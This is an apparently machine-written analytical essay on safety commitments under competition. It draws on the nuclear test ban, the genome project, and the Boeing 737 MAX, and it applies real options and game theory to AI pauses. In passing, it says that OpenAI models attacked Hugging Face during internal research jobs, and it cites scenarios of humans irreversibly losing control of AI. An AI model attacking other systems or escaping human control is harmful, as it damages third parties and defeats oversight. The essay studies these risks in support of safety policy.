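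Kennedy's first response was narrower than the Soviet action. He ordered only laboratory and underground tests "with no fallout", and the Soviet Union still had until 9 September to accept an offer to end all tests that produced fallout. The United States thus continued to avoid such tests for some months after the moratorium ended. Because the harm from fallout accumulates, Soviet tests had not made American fallout any less dangerous, and the health reason for avoiding it was as good as before. But the military reason for testing had become stronger, and in April 1962 it led the United States to resume tests that produced fallout.

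Agreed terms of exit might not have prevented any of this, since a government willing to prepare a large series of tests in secret during negotiations might also have ignored a duty to give notice. Such a duty would still have helped the United States by making a sudden resumption an open breach. Without one, the Soviet Union could argue that the Americans had declared themselves free to test in 1959 and that France had gone ahead with its own tests.

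The next agreement dealt with both weaknesses. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The National Security Archive points out that the treaty fell short of the comprehensive ban its negotiators had wanted, because it left underground testing legal.

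The US Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only with four safeguards, which were conditions on defence policy rather than safeguards on an AI model. Kennedy promised these to the Senate in September 1963. The United States would run an active underground testing programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, keep the facilities it would need to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. It kept the third promise into the 1970s by maintaining a base at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and a small fleet of aircraft fitted out as flying laboratories.

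The United States never used these preparations for an atmospheric test. The spending allowed it to respond in time if the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing again. It also helped win Senate votes, since senators who remembered 1961 could support a ban that would not leave the country unprepared. But the arrangement also let underground testing continue at a high rate for decades, so the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the development of weapons. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere after 1962, but fear of fallout and relief after the Cuban missile crisis also discouraged such tests, so it is impossible to say how much the preparations contributed.

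### The human genome after Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. From 1996, its laboratories followed a rule that researchers had agreed on at a meeting in Bermuda. Each laboratory was to post any assembled stretch of more than about a thousand letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, so that nobody could own the sequence by getting to it first.

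In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would read the whole human genome in three years. It planned to sell access to a database built on the results. The public project first broke the genome into large mapped sections. Celera's method was faster because it skipped this step, breaking up the entire genome at once and relying on computers to order the pieces.

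The project's leaders had about three years to respond, since Celera had so far only announced what it intended to do. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, published that October by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, moved the target for the complete sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003 and added a "working draft" due by the end of 2001. The National Human Genome Research Institute said that a third of the genome would be finished in 2001, and that the draft and finished parts together would cover at least 90 percent. In March 1999 the project's leaders moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000.

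Accounts differ on how much of this Celera caused. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* credited the earlier completion date to better technology, experience from large pilot projects and the work of foreign partners. The planning had also begun months before Celera's announcement, so the project might have chosen 2003 anyway. A management study from the IBM Center for The Business of Government treated Celera as the cause of a crisis in which Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project, changed its scientific strategy and organisation. The change of March 1999 is the best evidence for that view. The 2001 target was only five months old by then, and it is hard to see what other than Celera could have made it seem too late so quickly.

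The draft was a concession to the race, since a rough sequence is less useful than a finished one and takes time away from finishing. Some scientists feared that the project would announce a draft, declare victory and never do the tedious work that remained. This did not happen, mainly because the plan had kept the complete, accurate sequence as a separate goal with its own date. Collins and Venter announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals* calls the public project's version at that point a "rough draft" and dates the working draft to February 2001, which was still ten months ahead of the 1998 plan. The project declared the full sequence complete in April 2003, also ahead of its target. (The remaining gaps, which the technology of the time could not read, took other scientists until 2022.)

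Throughout, the laboratories kept posting their data every day, although the rule now helped their competitor Celera, which downloaded the public sequence and combined it with its own. The project also had a chance to give up the rule as part of a deal. It discussed a joint effort with Celera in late 1999, but the talks collapsed, partly because the company wanted to restrict commercial use of the combined data for several years.

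The data rule easily passed the test of whether a commitment still changes decisions in the right direction. Celera's arrival made the rule harder to keep but also more valuable, because there was now a real prospect of a company controlling the sequence. The dates had no such value, so the project could move them without giving up anything it had been set up to protect. It helped that governments and a charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the work. The Trust increased its funding within days of Celera's announcement. A project that depended on sales would have found it much harder to keep giving its product away.

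### Boeing and the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that would burn roughly 15 percent less fuel. Its rival Boeing had a slower plan. In early 2011 Boeing expected to replace its best-selling airliner, the 737, with an entirely new aircraft around the end of the decade, and in February its chief executive, Jim McNerney, said publicly that the company was going to build a new airplane.

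Boeing was shocked by how fast the Airbus A320neo sold. Airbus collected more than 600 orders and commitments for it at the Paris air show in June 2011. In July American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 aircraft from the Airbus A320 family. It also ordered 200 Boeing 737s, including 100 with new engines, a version Boeing's board did not approve until 30 August. Boeing had had about eight months to study the A320neo, but only weeks to respond once it was about to lose an important customer.

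Boeing dropped the new aircraft and developed the 737 MAX, a further version of a design that regulators had first certified in 1967. Once Boeing had promised the MAX to customers, it was committed to putting the aircraft into service in 2017 and to sparing pilots who already flew the 737 any new simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing met both commercial commitments. It delivered the first MAX in May 2017, and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not require simulator time.

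The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and made it much more powerful, but pilots' manuals did not describe it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

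Official inquiries asked different questions about the part competition played. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in its final report of September 2020, listed production pressure first among five themes. The staff wrote that great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. They also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

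In October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee reported nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, missing information in the manuals, and faults in maintenance. The committee did not list schedule pressure or competition with Airbus. This is weak evidence that competition did no harm, because accident investigators reconstruct what failed and seldom rule on a company's reasons. The same month, an international panel of regulators commissioned by the FAA found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed, and that the FAA had not assessed the system as a whole. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. It did not conclude that the rush to answer Airbus had caused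 the crashes.

There is a reasonable defence of Boeing's schedule. The programme took about five and a half years from launch to certification, which is not obviously too fast for a new version of an existing aircraft. The promise about simulators may have done more damage than the date, because it gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition that pilots did not need to know about. Competition led to that promise too, because airlines compared retraining costs when choosing between Boeing and Airbus. But Boeing could still have answered Airbus with the same aircraft while connecting MCAS to two sensors instead of one and telling pilots about it.

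### What carries over to AI

| Case | Time to respond | What changed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship guns, 1936–37 | Months of expecting Japan to refuse, but Britain had to order its guns before the answer came | The United States switched to 16-inch guns; Britain could not | The 35,000-ton limit, until 1938, and the exchange of information |
| Nuclear tests, 1961 | One day's notice | Underground tests within two weeks; atmospheric tests after almost eight months | The avoidance of fallout, until April 1962 |
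| Human genome, 1998 | About three years until Celera's target | Earlier dates and a new draft stage | Daily release of data and the goal of a complete sequence |
| Boeing, 2011 | Eight months after the A320neo's launch, but weeks once a major customer was leaving | Boeing dropped its new aircraft for the 737 MAX | The delivery date and the promise of no simulator training |

In each case, preparation mattered more than the length of the warning. The Americans could change their guns because they had designed for the change before Japan answered, and they were slow to resume atmospheric tests because they had taken their equipment apart. In AI, the equivalent would be safety staff, tests and security measures that a company pays for before it needs them. The comparison also gives some support to separating dates from purposes, as the genome project did. Boeing is a warning because it protected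 its promises to customers most carefully.

However, these are only four hand-picked cases. They are famous because something dramatic followed, and a rival's move that a planner sensibly ignored leaves much less of a record. Factors other than the design of the plans also affected the outcomes. The genome project had generous funders and improving machines, and public fear of fallout helped the test ban. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of the plans' design.

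The naval and Boeing cases also involve different kinds of harm. How well a battleship protects its owner depends on the battleships it might face, so a Japanese 16-inch gun made a British 14-inch gun less useful. A fault in a Boeing was just as deadly when Airbus had better engines. AI safety commitments cover both kinds of harm. A rival's unfiltered model can undercut a filter against weapons advice, so the naval treaties are a fair guide to that commitment. Boeing is a better guide to the danger of a model attacking other companies' computers on its own.

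Ships are also far easier to count than AI capabilities. A battleship takes years to build in a visible yard, and the 1936 treaty required its members to report each one's size, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel. Even so, after Japan left the treaty system, Britain and the United States underestimated the size of its largest ships by about a third. A model's abilities can change with further training or better software around it, without any outward sign, and even its developer may not know what it can do until testing is finished. Article 25's three months of notice and consultation were short compared with the time needed to build a battleship, but OpenAI released a new model just ten days after its "code red" in December 2025.

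## When does it pay to wait before committing?

In 1936 the British Admiralty had to choose between ordering 14-inch guns at once and waiting to learn which limit would apply. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, once more is known. A company that could build a factory but hasn't holds one, and so does a company that has trained a model but not released it. A company that acts today uses up its option and gives up whatever that option was worth.

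### Why waiting has value

Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and its owner can't recover any of that money. In a year, the owner will learn whether the factory is worth $180 million or $40 million, which are equally likely. The average is $110 million, so building today brings an expected gain of $10 million. But an owner who waits will build only if the news is good, gaining $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average. Waiting is better unless the first year's income is very large.

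This advantage disappears if the owner can undo the step, already knows the outcome, or cannot delay. An owner who could sell the factory for what it cost would risk nothing by building early. An owner who already knew the factory's value would learn nothing by waiting, and an owner whose offer of land expired tonight would lose the project. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most business investment is largely irreversible and can be delayed until more is known, so the problem is common.

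A rival makes delay riskier. If a rival has a three-in-four chance of taking the market during the year but could not dislodge a factory already built, the expected gain from waiting falls from $40 million to $10 million, and the owner might as well build now.

### The investment rule

In practice news arrives continually, not on one date. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a company should stop waiting in that case, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck presented the theory at length in their 1994 textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty*. The company should invest once the project's value V reaches

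V* = I × b/(b − 1),

where b is the positive root of

½s²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + L) = 0.

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is what the finished project would be worth today, counting all its future income.
- I is the sunk cost, the money that the company can't get back once it has invested.
- s is the volatility of V, or how much V typically moves in a year. An s of 0.2 means about 20 percent.
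- r is the yearly interest rate.
- d is the income that the company misses each year by not having the project, as a fraction of V. Leaving aside a rival's move, V grows on average by r − d a year.
- L is the yearly chance that a rival's move wipes out the project's value.

The rule comes from a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one. Suppose the company plans to invest when V first reaches some level C. It will gain C − I, but at a date it can't predict. A dollar received on that date is worth (V/C)^b today, so the plan is worth (C − I) × (V/C)^b. Raising C increases the gain but delays it, and the plan is worth most when C equals I × b/(b − 1). When b is large, delayed gains lose value quickly, so the company should not wait for V to rise far above what the project costs.

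If r = d = 0.04 and s = 0.2, roughly the volatility of the stock market, the equation becomes 0.02b(b − 1) = 0.04 + L. With no threat from a rival, b is 2 and the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. In the working-paper version, McDonald and Siegel (1982) gave this rule of thumb for any project with no expected growth whose s² equals the interest rate. They also showed that a chance L of the value dropping to zero has the same effect as adding L to the company's discount rate.

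| L | b | V*/I | Value of the opportunity when V and I are both $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $25.0 million |
| 0.1 | 3.19 | 1.46 | $13.7 million |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | $10.5 million |

The last column gives the value of being able to wait. A project worth exactly what it costs brings no gain if the company invests today, but without a rival, the right to invest later is worth $25 million. An L of 0.2, which means about an 18 percent chance of a ruinous move by a rival within any one year, removes more than half of that value. Waiting still has some value when L is 1, meaning the company expects such a move about once a year. Even then, the company should wait until the project is worth about 15 percent more than it costs.

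### How rivals change the answer

Whether a threatened company should hurry, as the falling multiples seem to imply, depends on what a rival can do to a finished project. Suppose again that the project costs $100 million and its yearly income fluctuates without any trend. With no rival, the company invests when the income reaches $8 million a year, which makes the project worth $200 million. If a rival can seize only an unclaimed opportunity, as in a race for a patent, an L of 0.2 lowers the required income to $5.3 million. If the rival can also wipe out the finished project, each dollar of current income is worth much less because the income may soon stop. With the same L, the required income then rises to $32 million, so the company should wait longer than it would without a rival.

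Safeguards also differ in how much value they would keep after a rival's release. A rival's unfiltered model would make a company's filter on weapons advice less useful, whether or not the company had already built it. The prospect of such a release is therefore a reason to doubt the investment, not to make it sooner. Protection for the company's own weights would keep more of its value, so it is a better investment when a rival might release such a model.

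Using L also assumes that a rival's moves arrive at random, whatever the company does. Option games combine real options with game theory, so that each company chooses when to move knowing that the other is choosing too. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys this work and describes a basic model in which two companies can each enter a new market at the same sunk cost. The first to enter earns more until the second follows.

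In the model, with the figures used above, a company with no possible competitor would enter when the market's income reached $8 million a year. If two companies can enter and would split the income equally, each wants to enter just before the other, so both plan to enter earlier and earlier until leading is no better than following. The first company then enters when the income is only $5.3 million, and the second waits until it reaches $16 million. At the moment of the first entry, each company's prospects are worth about $11 million, while a company with no competitor would hold an option worth $44 million. Some of the difference is the cost of a second entry, and the rest comes from sharing the market and entering too soon.

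Competition among more companies can reduce the value of waiting even further. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, called the effect dramatic: with enough rivals, companies invest almost as soon as a project is worth more than it costs. When companies don't know one another's costs, the best time to invest can fall anywhere between that point and the later one a monopolist would choose, depending on how much each company fears that another will invest first, according to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*.

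Rivalry doesn't always make companies move sooner, however. In one model that Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe, the first company to enter a market does so later when it has two rivals than when it has one, because it expects to have the market to itself for less time. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) studied markets in which following costs less than leading. Over some range of demand, each company in these markets waits in the hope that the other will go first.

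These models suggest that companies will tend to race to release AI models but wait for others to develop safeguards. Releasing a model early can win customers, while a new safeguard wins few, and a competitor may be able to copy it cheaply once someone has published how it works. Real options theory can thus explain both haste and delay in the same company. However, an early investment can also change what competitors do, and a company that values this effect may give up some flexibility to get it, a tradeoff Smit and Trigeorgis discuss in their book *Strategic Investment* (2004).

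### Which step can't an AI company undo?

The theory favours delaying whichever step is harder to reverse, so the answer depends on which step the company considers irreversible. If that step is building safeguards, the theory supports postponing them, because money spent on a filter that turns out to be unnecessary can't be recovered. But only part of safety spending is lost this way, since a company can move researchers to other work and use secure computers for ordinary business. It should count only the part it couldn't recover.

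Releasing a model can have irreversible effects beyond the money spent. A company that runs its model on its own machines can withdraw access, but it can't undo harm that users have already done. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall them all. Widespread use can also be hard to reverse even when the weights are unpublished. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they turn out to harm pupils' learning.

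A model can also be dangerous before release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal research jobs. A company that keeps a model private can still decide whether to release it, but it has already accepted some risk by training and running it.

Delay also causes irreversible losses. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, but it can't recover the lost months and may never recover its lead. In these terms, people who oppose unilateral limits are pointing to an option the company loses by waiting.

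### When possible harm is the reason to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to harm before anyone had written down the investment rule. They considered a planner who can develop wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and the value of the wilderness will become clearer over time. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will develop too readily. Preserving the land for now has extra value, called quasi-option value, because the planner can still act on later news.

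The same calculation applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings society $10 million in benefits this year. From next year it brings another $100 million if the model proves harmless, which is 80 percent likely, or a loss of $300 million if it proves dangerous. Publishing now is worth $10 million + $80 million − $60 million, or $30 million on average. If nothing new will be learned in the meantime, publishing next year is worth only $20 million, so publishing now is better. If the company will learn within the year whether the model is dangerous, it can wait and publish only a harmless one, which makes waiting worth 80 percent of $100 million, or $80 million. The $60 million that this information adds to the value of waiting is the quasi-option value.

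This result depends on the information arriving whether or not anyone publishes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it. If only publication could reveal the danger, waiting a year would still be worth $20 million, but publishing now would be worth more. AI companies learn in both ways. They can run laboratory trials with a harmless stand-in while a model stays private, but some kinds of misuse become visible only when many people use the model. A limited release to trusted users provides some of that knowledge while leaving the decision about wider release open.

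Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later proved that quasi-option value and the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's textbook are formally the same. The mathematics that justifies postponing a factory therefore also justifies postponing irreversible harm. A safety policy often involves both kinds of irreversibility, because the safeguard has a sunk cost and the harm it prevents may be permanent.

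*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example of such a case. A policy to stop a pollutant has a sunk cost of $2 billion and prevents damage worth an estimated $2.5 billion, so a standard calculation favours adopting it. In ten years, society will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. If 2 percent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1 percent disappears and nothing else changes, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. A modest difference in how long harm lasts can therefore reverse the decision. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs often have a larger effect than permanent damage in such models, so the models favour less protection than they would if they considered permanent damage alone.

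Pindyck finds that the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million when the possible damage ranges from $0 to $40 a ton instead of $10 to $30, although the worst case is now worse. A society that waits would adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, ten years late, and in the good case would be glad to have saved the money. Applying this result to AI without care would be dangerous, because the reasoning requires that society can still adopt the policy after receiving the bad news. If the bad news is itself a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a safeguard adopted afterwards can't repair the damage.

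In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the bad news is a disaster. An economy can switch, one sector at a time, to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be very harmful. In their illustration, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will come at some point. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It then does yearly damage worth between one and five times what a sector produces, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the risk, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years.

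The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up later. In the illustration, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. A faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its large future benefits make a short delay less important. This holds only if the potential damage is large. If it is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

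A rival's capability jump gives an AI company a stronger commercial reason to release its own model, while society may have a stronger reason to spread the technology slowly. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume a single planner who controls every sector, with no competitor abroad. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that faster adoption can be right if regulation prevents misuse. The illustration supports a gradual rollout across a whole economy better than it supports a pause by one company.

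### Option value in recent work on AI

Several papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replaces the yearly chance L with a fixed deadline. The leading company can fall at most twelve months behind its full-speed schedule before a rival might overtake it, and Gan asks how it should use those months. Gan takes the scenario's main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of it during that time.

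In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. An early pause therefore adds little risk while it lasts, because the existing model is weak, and the safety research done during it protects every later model. Research done during a pause near the end protects fewer models, and a dangerous model keeps running in the meantime. Such a pause could increase the total danger if the risk during it exceeded the risk that the new research removed.

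The company also has to use the pause for safety research. Gan assumes that a company learns about safety at half its usual speed if it devotes all its computing power to customers, and at 2.7 times its usual speed if it devotes all of it to safety research. Because its computing power keeps growing during the pause, after a year the company can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety.

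Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to meet the deadline and to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 5 percent in any month. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, the company needs at least 17 months of research to make the final model safe enough, and the deadline allows 30 months. If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any plan. If it is at least 69 percent, the regulator can keep both by having the company learn first and develop afterwards. At 69 percent, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

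Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan emphasises. The value assumed for it comes from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. The results are useful mainly for showing what someone must believe to favour a pause. The advantage of pausing early is more robust than any particular percentage, but it too depends on assumptions, namely that danger rises steeply with capability and that early research still protects much stronger models.

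*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also compares pausing alone with pausing together. A leader acting alone can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, and a pause of that length leaves a 29 percent chance of a global catastrophe. If both sides pause for 24 months, the chance is 6.7 percent. When the full-speed period is 36 months instead of 18, the figures rise to 49 and 26 percent. The exact numbers again depend on assumed levels of danger, but in both versions a lone leader can't wait long enough to get most of the benefit.

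*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends that a regulator who can control the pace of a technology cap how far it may grow in each period, and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The paper distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which requires a step that may be irreversible. Going slower now preserves the option of stopping later. The cap gives the best guaranteed result however the company learns, even if the company cares less about harm than society does. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later. But the model has a single developer under the regulator's authority, and no government has such control over AI today.

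In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue against heavy regulation now, because governments predict technology badly and rules are hard to remove. They still want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, secure testing and flexible legal powers. These take years to build, so a government that waits for clear danger will have no good options left. The United States' experience in 1961, after it had dismantled its nuclear testing equipment, supports this argument for preparation. The argument for delaying rules is weaker where the harm is irreversible, because even a well-prepared government can't recall published model weights.

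### Where the method runs out

The investment rule is less precise than it looks because an AI company can't measure its inputs. The threshold for investing depends heavily on one of them, the volatility s. With r and d at 0.04 and no threat from a rival, a company following the rule invests when a project is worth 1.4 times its cost if s is 0.1, but waits until it is worth 3.7 times its cost if s is 0.4. An oil company can estimate s from decades of prices, but a company deciding whether to build a safeguard has no comparable record of how the value of safeguards changes.

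It doesn't know V either, because no market sets a price on safety. McDonald and Siegel saw the same problem with public projects. A government can't sell the future benefits of a canal, so V is only the analysts' best guess at the gain in social welfare. For AI, informed guesses differ widely. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent with surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent, although these figures don't all refer to the same event or period.

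The single number L also describes a capability jump only crudely. A rival's release seldom destroys all of a safeguard's value, and it can make a commitment more valuable, as Celera's arrival did for the genome project's policy on releasing data. A company using the rule should therefore assess each commitment separately and apply L only to those that a rival's jump would make worthless.

A company can also claim to hold an option when it is only taking a risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when businesses should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every decision taken in steps is a real option. The company needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision still to make. A company that plans to add safeguards "when the evidence is clearer" meets these conditions only if, by then,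 it will still have the staff and time to build them and the harm will not already have happened.

Even with perfect information, the same option can have very different values for a company and for society. In the weight-publishing example, suppose the company receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the possible loss, $30 million instead of $300 million. Publishing now is then worth $84 million to the company and waiting is worth $80 million, so it publishes. Waiting is still better for society by $50 million, so the company has made the wrong choice for everyone else even though it applied the theory correctly.

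In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies across the economy also adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders would correct this, but the regulator would have to know the likely damage in each sector. If it can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous uses. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who knows less about the risks than the company does and can't rely on the company to report them honestly. It recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on the amount of experimentation, because the two together give the best guaranteed result whatever the company is able to learn.

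## Why bind yourself if circumstances may change?

The case for commitment starts from the fact that other people act on what they expect an AI company to do. The basic investment rule in real options theory leaves this out. The theory treats the freedom to decide later as valuable in itself. By that reasoning, the company should promise as little as possible, since it can always make a promise next year but may find it hard to take one back.

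### Good promises that are tempting to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of a flood plain to explain the difficulty. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it might announce that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build on the flood plain and the government ends up paying for the dams.

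Patents create a similar temptation. Once an invention exists, society gains if anyone may copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though the government's aims haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics presents this as the key insight of Kydland and Prescott's article.

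Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of the inflation and unemployment rates.

| What people expect | What the government does | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
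|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | Keeps its promise of no inflation | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| No inflation | Breaks its promise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 percent inflation | Whatever is best at the time | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If people trust a government's promise of zero inflation, the government can halve its loss by breaking it. People who understand this will instead expect 5 percent inflation, the only rate at which the government's best choice matches their forecast. The government then has the same unemployment as before, plus the inflation, and would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

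Even a policymaker who weighs the whole future at every step can still get a bad result, because by the time of each decision people have already acted on their expectations. Kydland and Prescott proved that choosing afresh each time gives the best outcome only if later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if that effect doesn't matter. They assumed that society agrees on its goals and that people can at least partly predict policy. They also set uncertainty aside, so their result doesn't show that a rigid rule is better than discretion when the world can change.

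Safety promises have the same structure whenever people rely on them. Researchers may join a company, and a government may put off regulation, because the company has said it will wait for safeguards. Once the company has these benefits, a rival's release gives it a reason to break the promise. Investors can also act like the people who build on the flood plain. If they expect the company to release its models on time whatever happens, they may finance data centres that only a prompt release can pay for, which makes the promise harder to keep.

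### Giving up a choice to influence a rival

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls how he came to the idea, as a graduate student, that having fewer choices can be an advantage. He quotes his early statement of it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

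Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to wait for safeguards or rush. The first number in each cell is company A's gain, and the second is company B's.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains more by rushing. B would wait if it were sure that A would wait, but it can see that A will rush, so both rush and each gains 1. If A makes itself unable to rush, B waits and each gains 3, so A is better off giving up the choice it preferred.

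The advice reverses if B would gain 4 by rushing while A waits. B will then rush whatever A does, and A's commitment only lowers A's own gain from 1 to 0. Supporters and opponents of unilateral limits often disagree about whether a rival would rush regardless. The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause was partly about this.

Even with a responsive rival, the commitment works only if the rival learns of it before deciding and believes that A can't undo it. A rival can easily learn of a safety policy on a company's website before deciding, but has little reason to believe the policy is binding if the company can amend it next month.

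### A race in which information adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum m, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

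A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If m is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it must cut its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. This happens when s equals the leader's advantage divided by e. With e at 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader therefore wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster. The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

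| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, m = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, m = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the first, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. A team that learns it has a big lead can't become any safer, but one that learns the race is close cuts corners. In the last row, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

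A rival's sudden release can have the same effect as the information in this model, because a company may learn from it that the race is closer than it thought. This is a reason for companies to bind themselves before such a release. If their commitments depend on what rivals do, somebody also has to watch the rivals, which can be difficult. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

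The paper doesn't cover a team that binds itself alone, but the outcome can be worked out from its assumptions. If neither of the two teams in the first row can bind itself, and each knows both capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42 percent and each team has a 29 percent chance of success. If one team irrevocably commits to complete safety, a rival that is ahead can also choose complete safety without losing its lead. A rival that is behind gives up only as much safety as it needs to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 17 percent, but the committed team's chance of success falls to 12.5 percent, while its rival's rises to 71 percent.

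In this model, a unilateral commitment makes the world much safer, but a company that cares only about winning would never make one. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and the result depends on the rival being just as good at safety and choosing as much of it as the race allows. Anthropic was worried about rivals who would be careless even without pressure. The model also has a single winner, and companies choose their level of safety only once, whereas real AI companies release one model after another and several can prosper at the same time.

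### Rules with an expensive way out

A promise can still become a bad one if circumstances change. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) recommended that central banks combine a simple rule that outsiders can check with discretion for rare shocks that nobody understands well enough to write into the rule. That discretion needs a limit, because otherwise any inconvenience could be treated as a rare shock.

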